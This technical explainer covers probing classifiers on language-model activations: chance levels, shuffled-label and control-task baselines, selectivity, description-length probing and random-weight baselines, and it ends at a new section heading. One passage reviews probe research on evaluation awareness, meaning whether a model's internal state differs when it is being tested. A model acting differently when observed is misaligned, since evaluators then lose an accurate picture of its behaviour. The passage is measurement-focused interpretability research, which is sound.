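# Why probes score above chance on randomised baselines, and what that means for measurement

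## Probes, randomised baselines and the meaning of chance

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property of a text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from the numbers inside a neural network. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it was not trained on, researchers take this as evidence that the network's internal state carries information about that property. The method dates from about 2015 and became popular in language model research between 2016 and 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, still lists probes among the most widely used tools in the field.

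A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One common way to find out is to repeat the procedure with some part randomised, so that the probe should have nothing to find. This randomised baseline should score at chance, but it often scores well above the chance level the researchers stated. The gap has several possible causes, with different consequences for the original result.

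### Activations, layers and probes

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens. These intermediate vectors are the network's activations, which many papers call hidden states or representations. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model common in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

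A linear probe takes one such vector $h$ from one layer and computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is an offset for each class, and $g$ turns the results into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible on a set of examples. It does not touch the network, whose own weights stay frozen. With only two classes $W$ shrinks to a single row of numbers, and that row is a direction in the space of activations: the probe measures how far each vector lies along it and puts a threshold somewhere. Some studies skip the training and build the direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. Others use a probe with a hidden layer or two of its own, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

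*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, an experiment by Bürger and colleagues. They ran Llama-3-8B on a dataset of true and false statements, collected the activations from layer 12, and after some preprocessing trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier was correct on 94 per cent of the test statements.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples partly by accident, so only its score on held-out items counts. The split between training and test items also needs care when items are related. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) collected hidden states while a model reasoned through a question step by step. They transplanted each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the state "recovering"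 if that run gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. Their probe predicts this label from the state alone. Because states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. This is a grouped split, which keeps all related items on the same side, so no probe was tested on a chain it had seen in training.

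So a good probe score supports a fairly narrow claim. According to the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, it shows that a specific family of functions, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, can use features in the activations to predict the property on held-out examples better than a baseline does. What follows concerns the comparison with the baseline.

### Reading accuracy and AUROC

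Accuracy is the share of held-out items that the probe labels correctly. It is easy to misread because it depends on how common each class is. In the experiments of Mehrafarin and Konstas, on average only 17 per cent of the states from Llama 3.1 8B were recovering. A classifier that labelled every state "failed" would be right about 83 per cent of the time.

They therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no ranking ability. Below 0.5 the probe ranks items backwards, so reversing its direction would turn 0.3 into 0.7. The classifier that always answers "failed" gives every item the same score and gets exactly 0.5, however rare the positives are. The probes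 for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, so given one recovering and one failed state from the same task, they ranked the pair correctly about five times in six.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, also avoids the problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it for probes for concepts such as intention and obligation, so its chance line is 50 per cent for every probe.

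### Three numbers that all go by the name of chance

For plain accuracy no such fixed line exists. Suppose there are $K$ classes and class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the items. Take a guesser that ignores the input entirely and names class $k$ with probability $q_k$. The guess and the truth are independent, so the expected accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

and everything depends on how the guesser picks its $q_k$.

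If the guesser picks all classes equally often, then $q_k = 1/K$ and, because the class shares add up to one, $A = 1/K$. This is the nominal chance level, which is what most people mean by "chance". If the guesser always names the most common class, $A$ is that class's share, $\max_k p_k$. No guesser that ignores the input can do better. If it names each class as often as that class occurs, then $q_k = p_k$ and $A = \sum_k p_k^2$.

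With shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent the three come out like this:

- equal guessing: $1/3$, or 33 per cent
- always the commonest class: 70 per cent
- matching the shares: $0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$, or 54 per cent

The three figures are equal when the classes are equally common. Otherwise, share-matching falls between the other two. A probe score of 60 per cent on this dataset is nearly twice chance by the first figure, but lower than the score from always choosing the most common class.

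The problem is much older than language models. Schlottmann (1989), in *A BASIC program for classification analysis using proportional and maximum chance estimates*, works through made-up data on 314 people in three diagnostic groups of 30, 75 and 209. The classifier gets 200 of them right, or 63.7 per cent. That is 4.5 standard errors above the 51 per cent expected from share-matching, which assigns people to groups at random in proportion to group size, but below the 66.6 per cent from calling everybody normal, the largest group. Following an earlier text, Schlottmann recommends the share-matching figure when the groups are nearly equal in size and the majority figure when they differ a lot. Since the two figures hardly differ for nearly equal groups, this comes close to recommending the majority figure in every case.

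For probes there is a further reason to do so, because a probe trained on activations that contain no information about the label can still learn the class shares through the offset $b$. If one class is common enough, the probe will name it nearly every time, and its accuracy will settle at the majority share. The proper chance level is the score to expect from a probe when the activations carry no information about the label, which here is 70 per cent rather than 33.

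### What each kind of randomisation destroys

Researchers can try to measure chance instead of calculating it, by deliberately disrupting one part of the experiment and running the probe again. They can disrupt at least six different parts, and papers tend to call all of the results a "random baseline" or a "control".

| What the researcher randomises | What this destroys | What it leaves in place |
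|---|---|---|
| Labels, across the whole dataset (global shuffle) | Every link between an input and its label | The activations and the overall share of each label |
| Labels, by word type (control task) | Any link between the label and grammar or meaning | A fixed rule from each word to its label, which a probe can memorise |
| Labels, within groups such as templates, sources or positions (within-group shuffle) | The link between item and label inside a group | Each group's own share of each label, so that knowing the group still helps |
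| The network's weights (random-weight baseline) | Everything the network learned in training | The real labels, and whatever an untrained network passes on from its input, such as which word it received |
| The input text, by scrambling word order | Order, and any meaning that depends on it | The real labels, which words occur, and how many |
| The probe's direction | The fit between the direction and the property | The real labels and every difference between the two sets of activations, which a random direction can catch by luck |

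The global shuffle is the most thorough of these for labels, and it can bring a probe's accuracy down to chance, as expected. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a probe sorts the evidence given to a model into three classes. Its accuracy ranges from 69 to 91 per cent across thirteen models. With shuffled labels, the average is 33.2 per cent, just under the one third expected by chance.

In the second row, "word type" means the word as a dictionary entry rather than one occurrence of it. In a control task, every occurrence of "bank" gets the same randomly chosen label.

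A within-group shuffle deliberately randomises less than a full shuffle. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a small model for categories of word meaning and shuffles labels only among tokens that match in frequency, length and type of character. If the matching is good, a score on the real labels above this baseline cannot come from those features alone. The baseline itself may well be above $1/K$, as it should be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this on a small scale, with probes that track a changing state along a sequence. Its control swaps whole label sequences, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On a task built on $S_3$, the six ways of reordering three objects, guessing uniformly would give 16.7 per cent accuracy, but knowing the position allows 17.7. The control probes score between 17.5 and 17.9, so using 16.7 as the baseline would have suggested a tiny effect where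 there was none.

Whether the surviving group information helps the probe also depends on how the data are split between training and testing. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffles labels within each person's brain recordings and refits the probe a hundred times. The average AUROC is 0.502, against 0.793 with the real labels. The shuffle preserves each person's mix of labels, but the probe is tested on people who were not in its training data, so recognising a particular person does not help. The paper notes that the test does not rule out every other confound.

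Baselines made from scrambled text need the same care. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) shuffles the words before a target word and measures how well a language model still predicts the target. It uses no classifier on activations, but the same reasoning applies because shuffling keeps all the words, which still indicate the topic. A shuffled passage containing "goal", "referee" and "penalty" is still recognisably about football.

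A baseline can still contain signal even if one of its steps is random. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026), probes predict readers' brain signals from a model's activations. The correlation falls to 0.001 when the signals are shuffled across words, and to about 0.01 when the activations are replaced with a fixed random vector for each word. A third control projects the activations onto 50 random directions, and the correlation is then 0.179, almost as high as with the 50 directions the study had selected. This control would badly overestimate chance, because 50 random directions together preserve much of the geometry of the original vectors, and a newly trained probe can use what they preserve.

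### The puzzle

Some elevated baselines are harder to dismiss. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word type one of 45 tags at random. A linear probe still predicted 71.2 per cent of the tags correctly, far more than any guesser that ignores its input could.

One current example is research on evaluation awareness, which examines whether a model's activations differ when it is being tested. Several studies build a direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that do not, then report how far AUROC gets from 0.5 at the best layer. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) rebuilt such directions after flipping the sign of each contrast at random, so that they held no information about evaluation. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, these randomised directions reached between 70 and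 116 per cent of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance from 0.5 was 0.190, while the randomised directions averaged 0.220 under one prompt format and 0.203 under the other.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Its random directions for six models give an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, and their AUROCs add up to 1, so the average has to be 0.5 even if single directions separate the classes well. Only the spread between draws is informative, and the paper reports that it is small. Noël's statistic ignores the sign and keeps the best layer, so chance separations in opposite directions cannot cancel out. The two papers also use different test sets, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole disagreement.

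The scoring rule also affects the baseline within a single experiment. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffles the labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The resulting AUROC averages 0.488 across all layers but reaches 0.622 at the highest-scoring layer. Either number could be reported as "the shuffled baseline". The real labels give 0.710 to 0.770.

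A probe that scores 80 per cent has gained 30 of a possible 50 points over a baseline of 50 per cent, but only 5 of a possible 25 over a baseline of 75. The index Schlottmann uses, which divides the gain over chance by the maximum possible gain, therefore drops from 60 per cent to 20.

Almost the same drop occurs in real data. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trains a probe to recognise ten emotions, and it reaches 63.6 per cent accuracy. Nominal chance is 10 per cent and shuffled labels give 10.6, so the probe seems to cover about 60 per cent of the distance from chance to a perfect score. But a classifier given only the words of the text reaches 54.6 per cent, and from that baseline the probe covers about 20 per cent of the distance. Both comparisons are sound. The shuffle tests whether the labels are related to the activations, and the word-only classifier tests whether the activations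 offer more than the text does.

A baseline meant to contain no signal can score above nominal chance for four main reasons. The probe may have learned the random task itself by memorising which label goes with which word. The activations may carry information that was already in the input, as they would even in an untrained network. The dataset may contain regularities, such as a fixed format for each class, that survive the randomisation and still predict the label. Or the baseline may be at the true chance level, which the researcher miscalculated.

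## The view that the baseline measures the probe

A classifier with enough weights and training data can learn almost any rule that links its inputs to its labels, even a rule invented after the network had finished training. Hewitt and Liang built their paper on this observation, arguing that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input without loss. So when a probe tags parts of speech correctly, the network may have separated nouns from verbs, or the probe may have learned to do so from the 39,832 labelled sentences in its training set.

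Researchers give the probe a second task, whose answers the network cannot contain, to find out how much the probe could have done alone. If it scores 93 per cent there, it can evidently store thousands of arbitrary facts about words. Most English words keep the same part of speech wherever they occur, so a probe that can store an arbitrary tag for each word could store the real tags just as well. It would then do well on the real task regardless of what the network had learned about grammar. On this view, the baseline measures the probe, as researchers intended, so a high score on it is not a flaw in the experiment.

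### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang worked with the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators marked every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control version takes four steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, independently of all the others. The draw follows the frequencies of the real tags, so a tag that covers 13 per cent of the words in the text has a 13 per cent chance of coming up.
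3. Relabel every occurrence of a word with the tag its type drew.
4. Train the probe on the same activations with the new labels, and test it on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on these invented ones. The second step keeps the comparison roughly fair, because the most common tag should be about as common in both tasks. The match is only approximate, since a few very frequent words such as "the" make up much of any text and each has whichever tag it was randomly assigned.

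A second control covers dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A fixed answer such as "the ninth word" would fail in short sentences, so the control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

### Why the control score has to exceed chance

Suppose a share $s$ of the words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A perfect memoriser gets all of these right. For the remaining words the training data offer no help, because each type drew its tag independently, and the best policy is to name the commonest tag, which is right for a share $c$ of them. The highest score one can expect is therefore

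$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

With 97 per cent of test words seen in training and the most common tag making up 13 per cent, a probe can score at most 97.4 per cent, by memorising the tag of every word it has seen and guessing the most common tag for the rest. Always guessing the most common tag scores 13 per cent. Real probes score between these two figures, depending on how easily they can identify a word from its vector and how many pairs of word and tag they can store.

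An above-chance score is therefore expected by design. A large probe can also memorise the training labels after a global shuffle, but those labels do not help it predict the labels in the test sentences. Memorising improves the score on held-out data only if the memorised units appear there again.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, encountered the opposite extreme. They used selectivity to track what two Pythia models (open models with checkpoints published from throughout their training) had learned at each stage. For five of their twelve properties, all five being statistics about short token sequences, they split the data so that no sequence type appeared on both sides, which sets $s$ to zero. The control probes then did worse than always guessing the average, and subtracting their negative scores raised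 selectivity above the real probe's score. For some properties, selectivity exceeded 1, the maximum possible score for any probe.

So selectivity depends partly on the vocabulary and the split. This may explain an odd result in Aduah and Meyer (2025), *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. They built a part-of-speech control for six languages and found selectivities between −0.82 and 43.13 points across seven models. AfriBERTa, one of the models, had its lowest selectivity on Igbo, which was in its training data, and its highest, 30.87, on isiXhosa, which was not. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low Igbo figures to poor coverage of Igbo's language family. But isiXhosa forms long words from many parts, so a test text contains many forms that the probe's training text lacks. That lowers the control ceiling and raises selectivity, whatever the model has learned.

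### What the probes did on ELMo

The original experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with a context-free word layer at the bottom and two contextual layers above it. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results on the first contextual layer as real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity. The bilinear probe is the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words.

| Probe | Part of speech | Dependency edges |
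|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear, default | 97.2, 71.2, **26.0** | 89.0, 82.4, **6.6** |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3, 92.8, **4.5** | 92.3, 93.0, **−0.7** |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3, 93.2, **4.2** | 93.9, 92.0, **1.9** |
| Linear / bilinear, dropout | 97.1, 67.3, **29.8** | 90.4, 73.7, **16.7** |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5, 93.4, **4.1** | 93.8, 93.1, **0.7** |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4, 94.1, **3.4** | 94.7, 93.5, **1.3** |
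| Linear / bilinear, tuned for selectivity | 97.0, 64.0, **33.0** | 91.0, 83.1, **7.9** |
| One hidden layer, tuned for selectivity | 97.2, 80.6, **16.6** | 90.5, 84.3, **6.2** |
| Two hidden layers, tuned for selectivity | 97.2, 81.7, **15.4** | 92.8, 89.8, **3.0** |

(The paper's running text credits the default bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7. Its table shows that this figure belongs to the version with dropout, and that the default is 6.6.)

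The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differ by a tenth of a point on the real tags, but by more than 21 points on the invented ones. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the hidden-layer probe about 1.07 million, and nearly all of that extra capacity seems to be used only when there is something arbitrary to memorise. On dependency edges, the hidden-layer probe even learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar.

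Dropout, which switches off random parts of the input or hidden layers during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes. It did little to make larger probes more selective, and on part-of-speech tagging it made them slightly less so. This is probably because dropout reduces overfitting, meaning a gap between training and test scores, and memorising a word list produces no such gap as long as the same words appear in both sets.

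Shrinking the probe worked better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer probe lost a tenth of a point on the real tags and 12 points on the control. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped with dependency edges but lowered accuracy somewhat. Training on fewer sentences helped for part of speech but badly hurt the dependency probes. The control score depends on the nonlinearity between the layers as well as the number of weights. A linear probe restricted to rank 10 has practically as many weights as a probe with 10 hidden units, yet it scores 64.0 on the control, against 80.6 for the nonlinear probe.

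A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly better from the first contextual layer (97.2) than from the second (96.6), and earlier studies had taken this as a sign that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity is higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which is easier to extract from that layer.

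Control accuracy is 71.2 on the first layer and, working back from the published figures, 65.2 on the second. Moving from the first layer to the second lowers accuracy by 6.0 points on the control but only 0.6 on the real task, which gives the second layer its 5.4-point advantage in selectivity. The probe becomes more selective because it identifies words less well, with no gain on grammar. This fits the paper's explanation, but it means that a rise in selectivity alone is not evidence that a layer encodes more of the property. The second layer is also not always more selective, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent across probes and tasks. The bilinear probe on dependency edges has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

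### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

The survey by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as the way to check whether a high score comes from the probe's capacity. It defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. For the check to work, some unit must also recur in the data and keep the same label each time. Otherwise, even a huge probe would score at chance on held-out data and look perfectly selective.

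Other recent work mostly confirms the original pattern. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes newer language models in several languages for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, and finds linear probes more selective than nonlinear ones throughout. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) checks its probes for word meaning against random labels, and on all five tasks accuracy is well below what the probes reach with the real labels.

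Some researchers have applied the idea to units other than words. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It assigns each question one fixed random letter from A to D, and attributes any above-chance score on these letters to the probe's capacity. That inference is sound only if the same questions appear in both the training and test data, because memorising the letter for one question doesn't help the probe predict the letter for another.

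Position in the chain of reasoning was a better candidate for a recurring unit in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study. States from early in the chain recover the right answer more often than later ones, so the probes might only detect position. To test this, they gave each position one random label, the same for all questions, and trained control probes on those labels. The control probes' average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.62, depending on model and layer, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the real labels. A linear probe can therefore recover something about position from these states and memorise a label for it, but this is not enough to account for the real scores.

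Control tasks do not suit every property. Belinkov notes that they fit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Aduah and Meyer gave up on one for named entities because a name can span several words, so the random label cannot be assigned to a single word type. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects them for probes that count how often a given letter occurs in a word. The real label is already a fixed function of the word ("strawberry" always has three r's), so a control task would no longer contrast a rule about context with a rule about words. The paper instead relies on a linear probe without an offset, which limits how much the probe can memorise, but a word that appears in both training and test data would still allow some memorisation.

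### Is it fair to punish memorising?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accept that probes need baselines but object to the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a problem about language. A lookup table with no learned weights can then solve the task optimally by returning the tag the word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. The accuracy they derive for this table is the ceiling given above, in a different form.

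They also ask why memorising should count against a probe, since knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at this. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations carry about a property. Any probe's error gives a lower bound on that amount, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore recommend always choosing the most accurate probe, however large, which is the opposite of the usual advice. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode it.

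The lookup table objection is a good one, but it weakens this view less than it seems to. Unlike the table, which receives words, the probe receives vectors that context has already altered, so it has to recover the word before it can look anything up. It is useful to know how well a probe of a given size does this, even if the task looks nothing like language. We can accept that memorising is part of linguistic competence, but anything the probe memorised from the labelled examples is not evidence of what the network learned from its own training.

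The argument for using the largest probe is correct about total information. But most researchers who probe a network want to know whether a property is easy to read off, and Pimentel and colleagues concede that their framework does not capture this. They call for others to define ease of extraction rigorously.

The control task clearly sets too high a baseline in one case reported by Wang and colleagues. Selectivity was negative at every stage of training for two properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend on context, whereas the control labels depend only on the word's identity, which a linear probe reads easily. Scores on the real tasks still rose steadily during training, so the representations did hold some information about these properties. Negative selectivity shows that memorising words is easier than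 the real task, not that the property is absent.

### The control score also depends on the network

A different objection comes from an experiment by Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022). In *Probing via Prompting*, they compared two ordinary probes with a method that uses no separate classifier. For this third method, they trained a short sequence of vectors, placed it in front of the text, and had the frozen network predict the label as its next token. They ran all three methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on a copy with random weights.

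| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / control | Random weights: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 | 13.14 / 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.01 / 69.58 | 47.89 / 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 / 48.75 | 38.84 / 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network, at about 20 points compared with 41 for the linear probe. Yet it learns almost nothing on the random network, which suggests that it contributes the least itself. Li and colleagues conclude that the control task rests on a false assumption, that only the probe can learn the random labels. If that were true, control accuracy should be the same on both networks, but it drops sharply on the random network for every method.

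The drop for prompting is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because prompting uses the network's own layers, so random weights damage the probe as well as the activations it measures. The two ordinary probes provide better evidence. Their accuracy falls by 24 and 13 points, which is enough to establish that control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations.

Hewitt and Liang would not disagree. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill, and their comparison of ELMo layers relies on control accuracy varying with the activations. The claim that a control task "can only be learned by the probe" is true of the random assignment of tags to words, but the probe still has to get the word identities from the network. The same table also supports selectivity, because real and control accuracy are within about three points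 of each other for both ordinary probes on the random network, which has no learned grammar to find.

### Pricing the probe's effort

A probe can reach similar accuracy on two tasks even if one was much harder to learn. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it assigns probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. This is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

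Bob does not have the trained probe, however, so the price must include it. In the online version of the code, Alice sends the first small block of labels with no help at all, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes (about 5.5 bits for 45 tags). Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out. The total is

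$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, $B_j$ is the set of examples in block $j$, and $h_m$ and $y_m$ are the activations and the label of example $m$. The probability $q_{j-1}$ comes from the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. Voita and Titov begin with 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

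If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe can learn it from the early blocks, and the later labels then take few bits to send. A control task has no such rule because each word's tag is chosen independently. Alice therefore needs extra bits to send the tag of each new word when it first appears, however many words came before.

They applied this to the same ELMo data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the first contextual layer, the accuracy gap looks modest, with 97.5 per cent for the real tags and 91.9 for the control. The code lengths differ far more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the control. On the context-free word layer, accuracy is higher for the control, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7 for the real tags. Every occurrence of a word has the same vector there, which is ideal for memorising. By code length, the control is still the harder task,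 at 302 kilobits against 173.

A second version of the code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes weights that don't shorten the total code. After pruning, the probe for the real tags on the first contextual layer kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the control probe kept 272 and 260. Pruning automates Hewitt and Liang's manual search for a suitable probe size. Code length is also more stable than accuracy across probe designs. Of ten designs tested on the word layer, eight were more accurate on the control task, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real task.

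Description length can favour either contextual layer of ELMo for parts of speech, depending on whether the control is included. Encoding the real tags takes 96 kilobits with the first layer and 115 with the second, so the first is better by this measure. The gap between the real tags and the control is 419 kilobits for the first layer and 602 for the second, so the second is better by that measure, as it was by selectivity. Only the first measure is about part of speech alone, because the gap also depends on the control.

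Description length separates memorising from rule-finding, but it scores a rule about formatting as well as a rule about grammar. If every positive example in a dataset starts with the same marker, a probe learns this within a few examples and the code is very short, so the method cannot catch this kind of error.

### Repeated units and shuffled labels

The probe-centred view explains a high baseline when each unit keeps a fixed label, the same units appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe has enough capacity to memorise the unit-label pairs. Hewitt and Liang's baselines of 71.2 and 92.8 per cent fit this description, as do the scores from giving each position in a chain of reasoning its own label. If the explanation is right, a smaller probe should lower the baseline, and a split with no shared units should reduce it to chance.

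To score above chance on randomised labels, a probe needs repetition in the labels as well as capacity. The control probes in *Refit the Probe*, which learn from swapped label sequences, have the same capacity as the real ones. On a task that tracks whether a running count is odd or even, they average between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, and guessing gives 50. On a bracket-matching task they average between 24.2 and 24.3 per cent, the level that position alone allows. The real probes get essentially everything right on both tasks, so the control probes had plenty of capacity, but there was nothing in the swapped labels for them to reuse.

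This view does not explain other elevated baselines. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a second control that shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. No state or position keeps a fixed label under this shuffle, yet linear probes still reach an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.55, because some positions have higher success rates than others and the shuffle preserves those rates. The evaluation-awareness directions that Noël randomised are a more serious counterexample. Each is a single vector with no hidden layer, and the random sign flips left no consistent labelling to learn, but the randomised directions still matched or approached the published scores. The probe could hardly be made smaller, so whatever separates the two sets of prompts must come from the activations, the data or the scoring method.

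## The view that the baseline measures what the input already contains

Researchers can also keep the original labels and train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing about grammar, sentiment or geography, yet probes trained on it often score far above chance.

On one view, it is not a problem that probes score above chance on a randomised network, because the labels are still correct for the words. "Quickly" is an adverb whether the network is trained or random. If random layers pass the words on in a readable form, a probe can learn which words go with which labels, as it could from the text itself. The baseline then measures how much of the label this probe can get from the input, and the finding of interest is how much higher the probe scores on the trained network.

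### How random layers keep the input

Take a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with freshly drawn weights. Its embedding table gives each token in the vocabulary a random vector. The vectors mean nothing, but a token gets the same one every time, and in a space with thousands of dimensions random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose $V$ tokens have vectors $e_v$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and each token has a label $y_v$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Adding up the vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives a direction $w$, and for any token $u$

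$$w \cdot e_u = y_u + \sum_{v \neq u} y_v \,(e_v \cdot e_u)$$

The terms in the sum are small and mostly cancel, leaving an error of about $\sqrt{V/d}$. With 500 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the error is 0.35, so a threshold at zero gets nearly every label right, and a trained probe can do better.

The layers above multiply these vectors by random matrices. A matrix with $m$ rows and independent normal entries of variance $1/m$ preserves the squared distance between two vectors on average, with a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/m}$, or about 2 per cent for 4,096 rows. Vectors that were far apart therefore stay far apart. A transformer also adds each layer's output to its input, so the token's own vector remains part of the sum at every layer.

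Attention, the step that moves information between positions, takes a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. When the weights are small and random, this average is nearly even, so each position's vector gains a rough mix of the words around it. Many models also add a vector for each position at the start, and random vectors are enough to distinguish positions. A linear probe can therefore recover the token at a position, something about the neighbouring words, and roughly where the position is in the text. It can also predict any label that depends on these in a simple way.

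In principle, the final state of a decoder-only transformer (the type that processes text from left to right) loses no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that such a model almost surely gives different prompts different final states. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They also prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into this zero-probability set, so the result holds after training too. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with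 the same state.

The theorem guarantees only that the states differ. A linear probe may still be unable to use the difference, and much of the disagreement about this baseline concerns whether it can.

### Untrained encoders in 2018

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) probed sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one vector. One was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions. A probe on the untrained LSTM identified the tense of the main verb 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent after training on English–French translation and 50 per cent for guessing. When the probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, it scored 88.8 per cent on the untrained LSTM and 58.3 per cent on the trained one, so training can evidently make some information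 harder for a probe to read.

The untrained encoder still drew on earlier training, because its input consisted of fastText vectors that other researchers had learned from large text collections. A plain average of these vectors, without the encoder, gives 89.1 per cent accuracy on tense. This is understandable, since the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences.

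One of Conneau and colleagues' tasks fits the input view less well. The probe had to detect sentences in which a different noun or verb replaced the original. Averaged word vectors score 54.2 per cent, close to guessing, but the untrained encoder reaches 73.3, and most of the trained versions do no better. Conneau and colleagues suspect some bias in the architecture and could see no clear reason for the encoder's mistakes. An untrained network can apparently give a probe more than a simple summary of its input does.

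In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomised the word vectors as well, and varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the probe. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in per cent for the best contextual layer. The trained network is a pair of language models, one forward and one backward, trained on 63 million sentences.

| Share of labelled data | Commonest tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
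|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10 per cent | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1 per cent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Training the LSTM adds 3 points when the probe has all the labels and 20 when it has 1% of them. Zhang and Bowman suggested that with enough data the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify the words near a given position, and the probes did better on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. So this explanation and the one about memorising probes both apply here, because the random network preserves the neighbouring words and the probe learns which tags go with them. This fails with few labels, probably because random vectors don't encode what nouns have in common, so the probe has to learn each word separately.

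The size of the margin therefore depends on the labelled dataset as well as the network. A researcher with many labels could conclude that training hardly matters for parts of speech, and one with few labels could conclude the opposite from the same two networks.

### A test against a hundred random networks

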